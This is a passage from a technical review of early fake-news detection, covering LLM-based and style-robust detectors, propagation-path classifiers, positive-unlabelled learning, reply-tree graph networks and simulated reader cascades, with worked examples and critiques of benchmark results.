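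GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Testing a newer model on the same stories wouldn't reliably show this either, because the fact-checks may have been in its training data. *Large Language Model Agent for Fake News Detection* (2024) has the model follow a series of checks designed by experts instead of answering a single question, and uses no labelled training stories. *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (2024) found that language models had more trouble with fakes about local matters.

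A model with web access can also search for other reports, but in the first minutes it may find nothing reliable, or only the fake story itself.

### When language models write the news

Many clues in the wording come from the habits of people who write fake news, and these clues weaken when a machine writes the article. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, cite an estimate that machine-written articles rose by 79% on mainstream news sites and by 342% on misinformation sites between January 2022 and April 2023.

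Su and colleagues trained ten detectors on true articles by people, fakes by people and fakes by ChatGPT. On the GossipCop stories, the detectors caught 98% to nearly 100% of ChatGPT's fakes, but only 56% to 78% of the human ones. Every machine-written article in the training data was fake, so a detector could catch ChatGPT's fakes just by recognising ChatGPT's style. The style would then be a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset for reasons unrelated to truth.

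Researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles, and the detectors flagged between 42% and 76% of the paraphrases as fake. In real use, such detectors would often flag true stories that reporters had polished with a language model.

Adding machine-paraphrased true articles to the training data helped, because machine writing was then no longer a sign that an article was fake. The share of true paraphrases flagged as fake fell to between 5% and 11%, and the detectors also caught 6 to 13 percentage points more of the human-written fakes. But this works only for the kinds of machine writing included in the training data, and language models change every few months.

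Much AI-made misinformation isn't text. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* examines 112 items seen in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026, including videos, fabricated audio, altered images and false statements by chatbots. A detector that reads only the text of a post would miss whatever is wrong with the video attached to it.

### Training against changes of style

A language model can also rewrite an existing story in another style. Wu, Guo and Hooi (*Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, 2023) tested how this affects detectors by having GPT-3.5 rewrite fake stories in the style of a mainstream broadcaster and true ones in the style of a tabloid. They then built SheepDog, a detector trained to ignore such changes in style.

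For each training story, GPT-3.5 writes a sober version and a sensational one. SheepDog must give the right verdict on the original, and it incurs a penalty whenever its verdict on a rewritten version differs. It also learns to name what is wrong with a fake, such as a lack of credible sources, from lists that GPT-3.5 supplies. Training minimises the sum of three penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{news}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}$$

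The first is for wrong verdicts, the second for verdicts that change with the writing style, and the third for naming the wrong faults. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for SheepDog and for RoBERTa, the close relative of BERT that SheepDog is built on. LUN is a dataset for telling reliable news from satire, hoaxes and propaganda.

| | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, original stories | 87.4 | 74.1 | 82.1 |
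| RoBERTa, restyled stories | 76.2 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| SheepDog, original stories | 88.4 | 75.8 | 93.0 |
| SheepDog, restyled stories | 81.0 | 74.5 | 85.6 |

Restyling reduced RoBERTa's performance on LUN almost to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that style is a useful cue in this dataset because satire, hoaxes and propaganda are each written in a distinct style. Restyling also misled a large language model used as the detector, as GPT-3.5's score on PolitiFact fell from 69.6 to 42.1.

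SheepDog recovers most of the loss on GossipCop and LUN but less than half of it on PolitiFact. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the rewritten training stories. Without them the LUN score drops back to 53.3, while leaving out the lists of faults lowers it by less than a point. The test also favours SheepDog, because GPT-3.5 rewrote both the training stories and the test stories.

SheepDog trains on a few fixed tones. AdStyle, introduced by Park, Han and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, uses a language model to search for new ones. In each of ten rounds, it generates 30 rewriting instructions and tries them on a small sample of stories. It keeps three that confuse the current detector, preserve the meaning and differ from one another, then trains the detector on stories rewritten in those ways. It uses the instructions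 that worked to guide the next round.

On restyled PolitiFact stories, an ordinary detector had an AUC of 0.85, SheepDog 0.90 and AdStyle 0.94. AdStyle's score was about the same as the ordinary detector's on the original stories. When Park and colleagues restyled the test stories with a different company's model, the AUCs were 0.83, 0.89 and 0.91, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on recognising one model's writing. On GossipCop, AdStyle did only slightly better than SheepDog (0.872 and 0.867).

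Rewriting a story with a different emotion can still make detectors less accurate. In *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o retell stories with joy, anger, sadness or happiness. SheepDog's accuracy on PolitiFact fell from 89% to between 72% and 84%, with the smallest drop for anger. ARG, which they ran with general background notes instead of its usual analyses, fell from 86% to between 69% and 74%. SheepDog's accuracy hardly changed on GossipCop.

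The PolitiFact figures are rough because the test set has only 90 stories. SheepDog scored 76% on the joyful versions and 72% on the happy ones, although those two emotions are nearly the same. Guo and colleagues also assume that a rewritten story keeps its original label, and they checked only some of the rewrites by hand. If GPT-4o softened or dropped a false claim while making a story cheerful, some predictions counted as errors may be correct.

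A detector that ignored style perfectly would classify calm and shocked reports of the Munich shooting the same way, which is an improvement, but it still couldn't determine whether there was one gunman or three.

### Replies that question the claim

Replies can add information that the text lacks. A witness may object, or a reader may recognise an old photo. Others simply ask whether the story is true. Zhao, Resnick and Mei (2015), in *Enquiring Minds*, based a detector on such questions. It only has to detect that people are asking, without working out whether the claim is false. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as the first semi-automatic approach aimed at early detection.

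A question alone is weak evidence that a claim is false, since people also ask about things that turn out to be true. The Munich shooting was real, yet the second English tweet that Nguyen and colleagues found about it, posted three minutes after the first, asked whether it was a terrorist attack. Questions are therefore more useful for finding claims to check than for deciding whether they are true.

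Nguyen and colleagues measured how useful openly doubtful tweets are over time. They calculated the share of tweets about an event that contain words such as "hoax", "rumor" or "not true", and ranked this feature against more than 50 others, including the tweets' overall tone and the average prediction of their single-tweet network. The best rank is 0.

| Hours since start | Words of doubt | Overall tone | Average single-tweet verdict |
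|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 12 | 1 |
| 6 | 38 | 15 | 0 |
| 12 | 21 | 23 | 0 |
| 24 | 8 | 33 | 0 |
| 48 | 2 | 32 | 0 |

Words of doubt are among the weaker clues in the first six hours but among the best after two days. Used alone, they gave an accuracy below 70% for the first 32 hours. The single-tweet network was useful from the start because it can use any tweet, whether or not the writer expresses doubt. With all features combined, accuracy was 82% after one hour and 91% after 48 hours.

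Even these hours can make detection look earlier than it was, because the researchers started the clock at the first tweet in the 48 hours before each rumour's busiest hour, and the rumour may have begun long before that. A detector in live use also couldn't identify the busiest hour in advance.

Useful replies take time to appear partly because they are rare. Gu and colleagues filtered three datasets for comments that interpreted the story or tried to verify it, and kept 3.8% of the comments on PolitiFact, 2.3% on GossipCop and 5.6% on Weibo. At those rates, a story with 20 comments would have about one useful comment at best. In the Banksy case, the objecting reply came more than three and a half hours after the earliest known post.

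Liu and Wu point out that replies questioning a story are scarce in its first minutes, so they rely on the sharers' profiles, which are available even when the sharers write nothing. Gu and colleagues try to make up for the lack of early replies by having language models write simulated ones before any real ones exist.

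## Classifying the sequence of first sharers

Liu and Wu's 2018 detector, propagation path classification, classifies a story using only the profiles of the first accounts to share it. They chose profiles mainly because there are few replies early on. The posts may also offer little text to analyse, since they are short and some contain only a photo or video. People who spread a fake story can plant supportive replies under it, and Liu and Wu consider profiles harder to manipulate.

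Rosenfeld and colleagues' results give the idea some independent support, since most of their program's score came from how many accounts each participant followed. But that program used large, complete cascades, while an early detector has only the first few dozen accounts.

### From profiles to a verdict

The detector describes each account with eight numbers: the length of its self-description, the length of its username, its numbers of followers, accounts followed and posts, the age of the account, whether it is verified, and whether location-tagging is on. All eight are available on both Twitter and Weibo. The detector then works in five steps.

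1. It lists the source account and the accounts that reposted the story, in order, and keeps the first $n$. It drops the times, so 40 reposts in a minute look the same as 40 in a day.
2. If there are fewer than $n$ accounts, it repeats some of them at random to fill the gaps.
3. A *gated recurrent unit* (GRU), a type of recurrent network, produces a summary of 32 numbers after each account.
4. Separately, a convolutional network applies 32 filters to the same sequence, three accounts at a time.
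5. The detector averages the output of each network over the whole sequence, joins the two averages into one list of 64 numbers, and passes the list through a few ordinary layers that give a probability for each label.

The GRU has two *gates*, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much information gets through. For the account at position $t$, with profile $x_t$ and previous summary $h_{t-1}$, the formulas are

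$$z_t = \sigma(U_z x_t + W_z h_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = \sigma(U_r x_t + W_r h_{t-1})$$

$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(U_h x_t + h_{t-1} \odot W_h r_t), \qquad h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

Training sets the weights $U$ and $W$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old summary goes into a proposed new one, $\tilde{h}_t$. The gate $z_t$ controls how far the proposal replaces the old summary.

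Each convolutional filter computes

$$c_t = \text{ReLU}(W_f \cdot X_{t:t+2} + b_f)$$

where $X_{t:t+2}$ holds three consecutive profiles, $b_f$ is a constant, and ReLU turns negative results into 0. Liu and Wu describe the GRU as capturing global variation along the path and the filters as capturing local variation.

A small example with four sharers, A to D, can be worked out by hand. Each has one feature, the account's age on a scale from 0 (new) to 1 (very old). If the weights keep both gates at 0.5 and make the proposal depend only on the current sharer's account age, $x_t$, then each summary is half the previous summary plus half of $\tanh(x_t)$.

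| Sharer | Age $x_t$ | $\tanh(x_t)$ | Summary $h_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (source) | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The average summary is 0.28. A filter with weights 1, 0 and −1 responds when the third account in a window is newer than the first. For A, B and C it gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For B, C and D it gives 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, which becomes 0 because it is negative. The average of the two filter outputs is 0.4.

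The joined list is (0.28, 0.40). Suppose the last layer doubles the second number to get a score for "fake" (0.80) and uses the first as the score for "true" (0.28). The *softmax* function turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(\text{fake}) = \frac{e^{0.80}}{e^{0.80} + e^{0.28}} \approx 0.63$$

Running the same four accounts in reverse order would give 0.49, so this toy detector would change its verdict.

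If the detector needed six accounts, it would have to repeat some. The sequence A, A, B, C, D, D gives a probability of 0.60, and A, B, C, C, C, D gives 0.56. The evidence is identical and only the random filling differs. (The published pseudocode also miscounts the copies and, followed literally, can stop short of $n$ accounts, although the text makes the intention clear.)

### Scores and baselines

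Liu and Wu tested the detector on the Twitter15, Twitter16 and Weibo datasets. Weibo stories are labeled either true or fake. Twitter stories can also be labeled "unverified" or "debunking of fake" (a post telling people that a story is false). The first row of the table is calculated from the number of stories with each label, and the other rows are the paper's results for a 24-hour deadline.

| Accuracy | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | Weibo |
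|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest label | 25.1% | 25.1% | 50.4% |
| Questions in replies (Zhao and colleagues' method) | 40.9% | 41.4% | 73.2% |
| Users, language and structure (Kwon and colleagues' method) | 56.5% | 58.5% | 84.9% |
| Recurrent network on replies (Ma and colleagues' method) | 64.6% | 63.3% | 91.0% |
| Comparison of propagation trees | 75.0% | 73.2% | not given |
| Path classifier, GRU only | 81.1% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
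| Path classifier, filters only | 80.3% | 84.7% | 91.9% |
| Path classifier, both | 84.2% | 86.3% | 92.1% |

The paper's tables and abstract give accuracies of about 85% on Twitter and 92% on Weibo, as does the review *SOK* (2021). One sentence in the paper swaps the two figures by mistake. The higher Weibo figure doesn't mean that Weibo's fakes are easier to spot, because the detector chose between two labels on Weibo and among four on Twitter, which is harder.

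The path classifier had a large lead on Twitter, but on Weibo it beat the network that reads replies by only 1.1 points. The random split left about 1,049 Weibo stories for testing, so the difference is about 12 stories. The benefit of combining the two networks is also uncertain. On Twitter16, with about 184 test stories, the full detector beat the filters alone by 1.6 points, or about three stories.

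The stronger result is that the path classifier kept its accuracy with deadlines shorter than 24 hours, while the methods based on replies and trees lost much of theirs. The path classifier's accuracy levelled off once the sequence reached about 40 accounts on Twitter and 30 on Weibo, so later activity that day could not change its classification.

The experiments do not show whether the order of the sharers matters. They include no version of the detector that uses the same profiles without their order, for example by averaging them before they enter any network. If such a version scored about as well, the detector's results would mainly reflect who shares fake stories early, rather than the order in which they share them.

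### Where the five minutes come from

Five minutes is how long these stories took to collect 30 or 40 reposts, so the figure depends on how popular the stories were. Liu and Wu's counts show that they were popular.

| | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 1,490 | 818 | 4,664 |
| Posts | 331,612 | 204,820 | 3,805,656 |
| Average posts per story | 223 | 250 | 816 |
| Accounts the detector needs | 40 | 40 | 30 |
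| Share of an average story | 18% | 16% | 4% |

Most cascades never get that far, and two-thirds of the cascades in Vosoughi and colleagues' data had no retweets. If nobody has reposted a story, the path classifier has to fill all 40 places with copies of the source account and classify the story from that one profile.

Averages can also hide many small cascades in the benchmarks. Cai and Zafarani found a median of only 14 posts per cascade in their version of Twitter16. Liu and Wu may have counted different posts, but if their median was close to 14, more than half of their Twitter16 sequences contained repeats.

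More accurately, the detector classifies a story by the time 40 accounts have shared it. This is still useful because a platform could run the detector whenever a story reaches that number, and stories that never reach it do less harm.

### Profiles collected after the story

The original datasets had no information about users, so Liu and Wu downloaded the profiles themselves through Twitter's programming interface. They did this for datasets that other researchers had already published, the two Twitter ones in 2017. It follows, though Liu and Wu don't say so, that the profiles probably show the accounts as they were months or years after the stories spread. They describe no way of restoring the earlier values. (Twitter's interface can't have supplied the Weibo profiles, so the age of those is unclear.)

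Some of the eight features, such as the date an account joined, hardly change, but others can change within weeks. *Predicting Rising Follower Counts on Twitter Using Profile Information* (2017) compared two downloads of the same accounts, one from September and early October 2016 and one from mid-November, and found that 43.9% had gained followers.

Accounts also disappear. *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13* (2020) found that about 7% of the accounts in a stream of tweets about COVID-19 no longer existed, because their owners had deleted them or Twitter had suspended them. If accounts that spread fake stories vanish more often than others, data downloaded late will be missing more sharers from fake stories than from true ones, and a classifier could use those gaps to guess the label.

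Profiles collected after a story has spread can therefore cause *leakage*, which means that the data contain information a detector would not have in real use. An account might gain thousands of followers because its story went viral, or lose them after a fact-check. It is impossible to tell from the published scores how much these changes matter. They may only add noise, in which case detectors would work better with profiles collected earlier. A fair test would need profiles saved at the moment of each repost.

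Collecting each profile only once may also have let the network recognise accounts it had seen in training. An account that appears in several stories would have the same eight numbers every time, and exact counts of followers and posts can identify it almost as well as its name. Because the split was random, the same account could appear in both training and test stories. Most accounts can't have helped the network in this way, since Twitter15 has 276,663 accounts for 331,612 posts, but source accounts that posted many of the stories might have.

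The claim that profiles are hard to manipulate is also doubtful. *The Follower Count Fallacy* (2018) compared Twitter users who had bought followers with randomly chosen users and found no significant difference in their numbers of followers, friends or tweets. Anyone who knows that a detector looks at the first 40 accounts to share a story could arrange for 40 respectable-looking accounts to be the first to share a fake one.

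### Adding what the sharers write

Two years later, Liu and Wu (2020) combined the profiles with any words the sharers added. Their detector, FNED (fake news early detection), has three new parts.

The first builds what Liu and Wu call a *status-sensitive crowd response*. According to *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021), a convolutional layer turns the text of a response into a list of numbers, another layer does the same for the user's profile, and FNED joins the two lists. FNED therefore represents "This is not true" from a ten-year-old verified account differently from the same words posted by an account created yesterday. The survey presents FNED as a simplification of an earlier detector, CSI. CSI gave each user a score based on the interactions of all users in the dataset, while FNED needs only the response and the profile.

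The second part is *position-aware attention*. Ordinary attention weights each response by its content. FNED also uses the response's position in the sequence, assuming that an early response may mean something different from a late one. This is more direct than the path classifier's method, which averages over the whole sequence and can weaken the influence of position.

The third part, *multi-region mean-pooling*, averages over windows of several sizes. This helps keep a strong signal from being diluted when there are few responses and zeros fill the remaining places. For example, if three responses each have a value of 0.9 and the other 47 places are empty, the average over all 50 places is 0.054, while the average over a window covering only the three responses is 0.9.

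Liu and Wu report that FNED is over 90% accurate on two datasets within five minutes of a story's first appearance and before its 50th retweet. But if a story has only three reposts after five minutes, FNED has very little data for classifying it. The text may also add little that early, because few sharers write anything.

### Learning from a few known fakes

FNED also claims to reach this accuracy with only 10% of the fake stories labelled. It uses *positive-unlabelled learning*, or PU learning, in which the program gets some stories known to be fake (the positives) and many unchecked stories, some fake and some true. It gets no stories known to be true. This suits early detection because fact-checkers mostly publish verdicts on false claims and leave nearly everything else unchecked.

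It may seem impossible to learn the difference between two groups from labelled examples of only one. The method works by subtraction. Let $\pi$ be the share of all stories that are fake, and let $\ell(f, +1)$ and $\ell(f, -1)$ be the penalties a detector $f$ gets on a story if the right answer is "fake" or "true". With full labels, training would minimise the average penalty

$$R(f) = \pi\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{fake}}[\ell(f,+1)] + (1-\pi)\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[\ell(f,-1)]$$

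where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over a group. The second term needs true stories, which the program can't identify. But the unlabelled pile is a mixture of fake and true stories in known proportions, so one can take the penalty for the whole pile and subtract the part due to fakes:

$$(1-\pi)\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[\ell(f,-1)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}[\ell(f,-1)] - \pi\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{fake}}[\ell(f,-1)]$$

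Every term on the right-hand side can be estimated from the available data. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach as its main example of a large family of methods. Other methods first pick out unlabelled stories that are very likely to be true, then train on them in the usual way.

The same subtraction works with simple counts. Suppose 10% of 1,000 unlabelled stories are fake, and a detector flags 80% of the known fakes and 120 of the unlabelled stories. It probably caught about 80 of the 100 unlabelled fakes, so about 40 of its 120 flags are wrong, although we can't tell which ones. Its precision is about 67%.

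This depends on knowing $\pi$. If only 5% of the pile is fake, the same detector catches 40 fakes and wrongly flags 80 true stories, so its precision is 33%, even though nothing in its output has changed. Researchers can look up the share of fakes in a benchmark, but on a platform they would have to estimate it, and it varies by topic and week.

The method also needs the known fakes to resemble the unknown ones. According to *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), one of the most influential PU methods assumes that the labelled examples are a random subset of all the positives. This holds when researchers hide 90% of a benchmark's labels at random. But fact-checkers prefer claims that are spreading widely and that they can check, so a detector trained on their choices may treat the fakes they tend to ignore as true. Some newer methods try to model how the labelled examples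 were chosen, but they have to make assumptions about that choice.

Wang and colleagues found two problems in how researchers test PU methods. Many researchers tune their programs on a validation set that includes negative examples (here, known true stories), even though PU methods are supposed to work without them. Researchers who have such examples could use ordinary training instead, which often works better. So the claim that a method needs only 10% of the labels is weaker if researchers used the other labels to choose its settings.

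The other problem concerns the unlabelled pile. If researchers take some fakes out of a dataset to serve as labelled examples, the remaining pile contains a smaller share of fakes than the original. With a fraction $c$ of the fakes labelled, the new share is

$$\bar{\pi} = \frac{(1-c)\,\pi}{1 - c\,\pi}$$

In a dataset that is half fake, labelling 10% of the fakes lowers the share of fakes among the unlabelled items from 50% to 47.4%. Labelling half of them would lower it to 33.3%. At 10%, an error of this kind would hardly affect a result like FNED's, and the choice of which fakes get labels is a much bigger concern.

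*LOSS-GAT* (2024) starts with labels for 10% to 30% of the data, all of them for fake stories. It links stories with similar texts and spreads the labels along those links, then trains a graph network. It was the most accurate of the methods compared, most of which also learned from one labelled class.

### Later tests and uses

The 2018 paper has been influential, and Liu and Wu's university listed 608 Scopus citations for it in early 2026. But not every paper that cites it tests the path classifier again. For example, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2020) copied its published scores into their comparison in *Early Detection of Fake News by Utilizing the Credibility of News*. Their own detector, SMAN, uses the story's text and learns which publishers and users have shared fakes before. It reached 92.9% on Twitter15, 93.5% on Twitter16 and 95.1% on Weibo. Without the training on credibility, its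 scores fell to 86.3%, 85.1% and 91.1%, close to those of the path classifier.

Bansal, Paka and colleagues (2021), in *Combining exogenous and endogenous signals with a semi-supervised co-attention network*, tested both of Liu and Wu's detectors on other data, along with their own detector, ENDEMIC, which also searches the web for related reports. Their main dataset is a set of tweets about COVID-19. For the early test, they chose small groups of tweets about rumours that had not yet become popular and limited how old each tweet could be.

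| Accuracy | Path classifier | FNED | ENDEMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 tweets, general test | 86.1% | 91.1% | 93.7% |
| COVID-19 tweets, early test | 83.1% | 90.1% | 91.8% |
| Early test, changeable features hidden | 85.5% | 89.2% | 92.8% |
| PolitiFact | 88.5% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| GossipCop | 79.1% | 83.2% | 84.7% |

This appears to support FNED, which stayed at about 90% on every dataset except GossipCop. Labelling every story true scored 81.4% on the version of GossipCop that Hu and colleagues used, so the GossipCop scores are less impressive than they look.

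The third row raises doubts about the comparison. Because follower counts and similar features change over time, Bansal and colleagues replaced each detector's changeable inputs with a blank marker. They list the propagation paths as the input hidden from the path classifier. The original detector uses only those paths, yet its accuracy rose from 83.1% to 85.5% when they were hidden. Bansal and colleagues also say both detectors rely on unchanging features such as text, which the 2018 detector doesn't read. Either their version had other inputs or a program can score about 85% on this test with almost no evidence. In both cases, the results are weak evidence about whether the profiles of early sharers reveal a fake.

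*SMSD* (2026) combines similar profile data, such as account age, verified status and the ratio of followers to accounts followed, with a user's writing, activity and network to find people who spread false stories. *MVAN* (Ni, Li and Kao, 2025) classifies the stories themselves and, like Liu and Wu's method, doesn't use replies. It adds the text of the source tweet and uses attention to highlight suspicious words and sharers. It also replaces the sequence of sharers with a graph, because a list of accounts in time order leaves out who reposted from whom.

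## Reading reply trees and estimating the spread not yet seen

A reply of "Exactly!" supports a fake story if it answers the story itself, but disputes it if it answers someone who has just called the story false. A detector that takes the replies as a list in time order can't tell the two apart, which is the main argument for giving it the whole reply tree. But most stories have only a very small reply tree in their first hour.

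### Recursive networks

*Rumor Detection on Twitter with Tree-structured Recursive Neural Networks* (Ma, Gao and Wong, 2018) starts from the hypothesis that a reply denying a false story should attract agreement, while a reply denying a true story should itself be questioned and denied. The useful signal is therefore the stance of each reply towards the post it answers, which a count of supportive and doubtful words across all the replies would miss.

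To capture this, they adapted the GRU, the recurrent network that Liu and Wu ran along their list of sharers. A network can work through a tree in two directions. The bottom-up version starts with the replies that nobody answered and works towards the source post. For post $j$, it adds up the summaries $h_s$ of the direct replies, $S(j)$, and mixes the total with a proposal $\tilde{h}_j$, which depends on the post's own words and on that total:

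$$h_S = \sum_{s \in S(j)} h_s, \qquad h_j = (1 - z_j) \odot h_S + z_j \odot \tilde{h}_j$$

The gate $z_j$ works as it does in the path classifier. The summary at the source post represents the whole tree. The top-down version replaces $h_S$ with the summary of the post that $j$ replies to, so each summary describes the path from the source to one post. It then takes the summaries at the ends of all the branches and keeps the largest value of each number across them.

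Ma and colleagues used only the words of each post and removed plain retweets, which add no text. The table gives accuracy over four labels.

| Accuracy | Twitter15 | Twitter16 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, replies in time order | 64.1% | 63.3% |
| Recursive network, bottom-up | 70.8% | 71.8% |
| Recursive network, top-down | 72.3% | 73.7% |

The network in the first row is a special case of the other two, with exactly one reply under each post. Using the real tree instead adds 7 to 10 points.

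Both versions matched the final accuracy of the best earlier method after about 8 hours, or about 90 tweets, while the earlier method took about 36 hours. That was a large improvement in 2018. For the Crabtree story, though, a verdict after 8 hours would have come at about 5.45am, more than five hours after Nathan Ruser explained the fabrication on X.

### Passing messages down and up the tree

A recursive network has to work through the tree one level at a time, while a graph network updates every post at once by passing messages along the links. Bian, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks*, ran such a network twice over each tree, once with messages going from each post down to its replies and once with messages going up. They called the result Bi-GCN. One round of messages is

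$$H_k = \sigma(\hat{A} H_{k-1} W_{k-1})$$

Here $H_{k-1}$ is a table with one row of numbers for each post, $W_{k-1}$ holds weights that the network learns in training, and $\sigma$ turns negative results into 0. The matrix $\hat{A}$ records which posts receive messages from which others. If post $i$ receives from another post $j$, the entry in row $i$, column $j$ is $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ is one plus the number of other posts that $i$ receives from. Each post also keeps a share $1/d_i$ of its own numbers.

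A tree of four posts is enough to show one round. Reply A says the story is false, and B answers A with "Exactly!" Reply C answers the source with "Really?" Each post has one number for how much doubt its own words express, and the weight is 1.

In the top-down pass, the source receives from no other post, so its $d$ is 1. Each reply receives from one post, so its $d$ is 2. B's new number is half of A's old number plus half of its own, or 0.5. In the bottom-up pass, the source receives from A and C, so its $d$ is 3. A receives from B, so its $d$ is 2. B and C receive from no other post, so each has a $d$ of 1. The source's new number is $0/3 + 1/\sqrt{3 \times 2} + 0.4/\sqrt{3 \times 1} \approx 0.64$.

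| Post | Doubt in its own words | After top-down pass | After bottom-up pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| A, "This is false" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, "Exactly!" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C, "Really?" | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

In the top-down pass, A's doubt changes the number for B's reply, "Exactly!". If B had replied to the source instead, its number would have stayed at 0 and the top-down average would have been 0.18, even though the wording of all four posts would be the same.

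A second round carries information one link further, so B can influence the source. Bi-GCN uses two rounds and 64 numbers per post. After each round, it attaches the source post's earlier numbers to every other post, because the source usually contains the most information. It averages over the posts in each direction, joins the two averages and computes a verdict from them. In each pass through the training data, it ignores a random 20% of the links, which makes it harder for the model to memorise particular trees.

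Bian and colleagues report accuracies of 88.6% on Twitter15, 88.0% on Twitter16 and 96.1% on Weibo. They also ran Liu and Wu's path classifier on the same datasets and got 47.7%, 56.4% and 91.6%. The Weibo figure is close to the 92.1% that Liu and Wu reported, but the Twitter figures are 37 and 30 points below theirs. Bian and colleagues don't explain the gap or describe the profiles they used, which may have differed from Liu and Wu's. Still, an independent attempt to repeat the Twitter result failed by a wide margin, which is a much better reason for caution than the small differences between methods in Liu and Wu's own table. (The same paper removes one doubt about the path classifier. Every story in its version of Twitter16 has at least 81 posts, so the 40 places should usually fill up with real accounts in the end.)

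It is less clear how much of Bi-GCN's accuracy comes from the tree. The version that passed messages in both directions was always better than one that ignored direction, but the versions that used only one direction were not always better. Every version lost accuracy without the extra copies of the source post. The tree's contribution matters for early detection because, when the source post is the only post, $\hat{A}$ is 1 and Bi-GCN becomes an ordinary text classifier. When the first few replies all answer the source directly, the tree is a star, and no reply can receive information from another in the top-down pass.

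Bian and colleagues found that Bi-GCN beat four earlier methods at every deadline, and they conclude that structure helps early detection too. But they didn't compare it with a network that reads only the source post, so the post's text may account for much of the early accuracy.

### With a tenth of the spread

Gu and colleagues made that comparison in January 2026. They took versions of PolitiFact and GossipCop that include the full spread of each story, and cut every cascade to its first 10% or 30% of interactions. The last row of the table is calculated from the number of stories with each label.

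| Accuracy | PolitiFact, 10% | PolitiFact, 30% | GossipCop, 10% | GossipCop, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-GCN | 66.1% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 84.1% |
| Simpler graph network | 70.6% | 78.2% | 79.1% | 81.4% |
| UPFD | 86.0% | 88.6% | 82.4% | 86.7% |
| PSGT | 86.3% | 87.2% | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| BERT, text only | 78.4% | 78.4% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Always giving the commonest label | 59.3% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |

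With a tenth of the spread, Bi-GCN scored 12 points lower on PolitiFact than a BERT model that used no spread data. With 30%, it was still slightly behind. On GossipCop, it was already two points ahead of BERT with a tenth of the spread, so a detector that relies on a small part of the spread doesn't always do worse than one that ignores it.

The two stronger methods extract more information from each interaction. UPFD adds the article's content and each sharer's past posts, which are available as soon as someone shares the story. PSGT is a graph transformer, a graph network built from attention layers, that filters out uninformative interactions and analyzes the tree at several scales. But L-Defense, which uses a language model to write justifications and which Gu and colleagues class as content-based, scored 88.0% on PolitiFact, higher than any of the propagation methods did with 10% of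 the spread.

These deadlines are shares of a finished cascade, so the table can't say how many minutes each detector would have needed.

### Predicting the rest of a cascade

A program can learn from past stories how cascades that begin a certain way usually develop. In *Embedding Partial Propagation Network for Fake News Early Detection*, Silva, Han and colleagues (2020) worked on turning an incomplete network into a useful list of numbers. *Propagation2Vec* (2021) extended this work by using attention to give some posts, and some of a story's several cascades, more weight than others. It then reconstructs a representation of the complete network from the part visible at the deadline, and uses that representation to classify the story.

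One simple way to train such a predictor is to take finished cascades and hide everything after the deadline $T$. If $G_T$ is the visible part and $e(G)$ is the list of numbers that represents the complete cascade, training adjusts the predictor $g$ to make

$$\lVert g(G_T) - e(G) \rVert^2$$

as small as possible on average. In live use the program has only $G_T$, and $g(G_T)$ stands in for the rest.

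An estimate of the later spread can't predict an event that nothing in the early spread points to. The invented story had 100 reposts after five hours and then either stopped at 110 or, thanks to a celebrity, reached 1,000. If past cascades with the same beginning split evenly between those two outcomes, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 555 reposts, although none of those cascades ended at that size.

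The method can learn more from each training story, because the finished cascade may contain hundreds of posts, whereas a label is a single fact. A network trained only on labels could in principle find the same patterns in $G_T$, but it might need far more labelled stories. *Propagation2Vec* reports state-of-the-art results for its time using only early-stage networks. It still needs some spread, so it cannot be used at the moment of publication.

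### Simulating the readers

Other researchers generate the missing reactions. *CogniDir* (2025) lists attempts going back to 2020 to have programs write extra comments for stories with too few. Gu and colleagues simulate an entire cascade. In their system, AVOID, the language model DeepSeek-V3 plays a network of readers who see the story, react to it and pass it on.

1. A BERT classifier estimates the probability that the story is fake. If it is confident, its verdict stands. Only the remaining hard stories go to the simulator.
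2. The simulated readers have personas drawn from real comments on the training stories. A program groups the comments by topic and then by viewpoint, and picks a few from each group that are typical but differ from one another. The language model writes a persona to fit them and a comment in that persona's voice. If the comment is too unlike the real ones, it revises the persona.
3. Most agents are sharers, who can view, like, comment on or forward the story. A few are verifiers, modelled on the most influential 5% of users and on those of their comments that cite sources. Verifiers can also check the story with outside tools and broadcast a warning.
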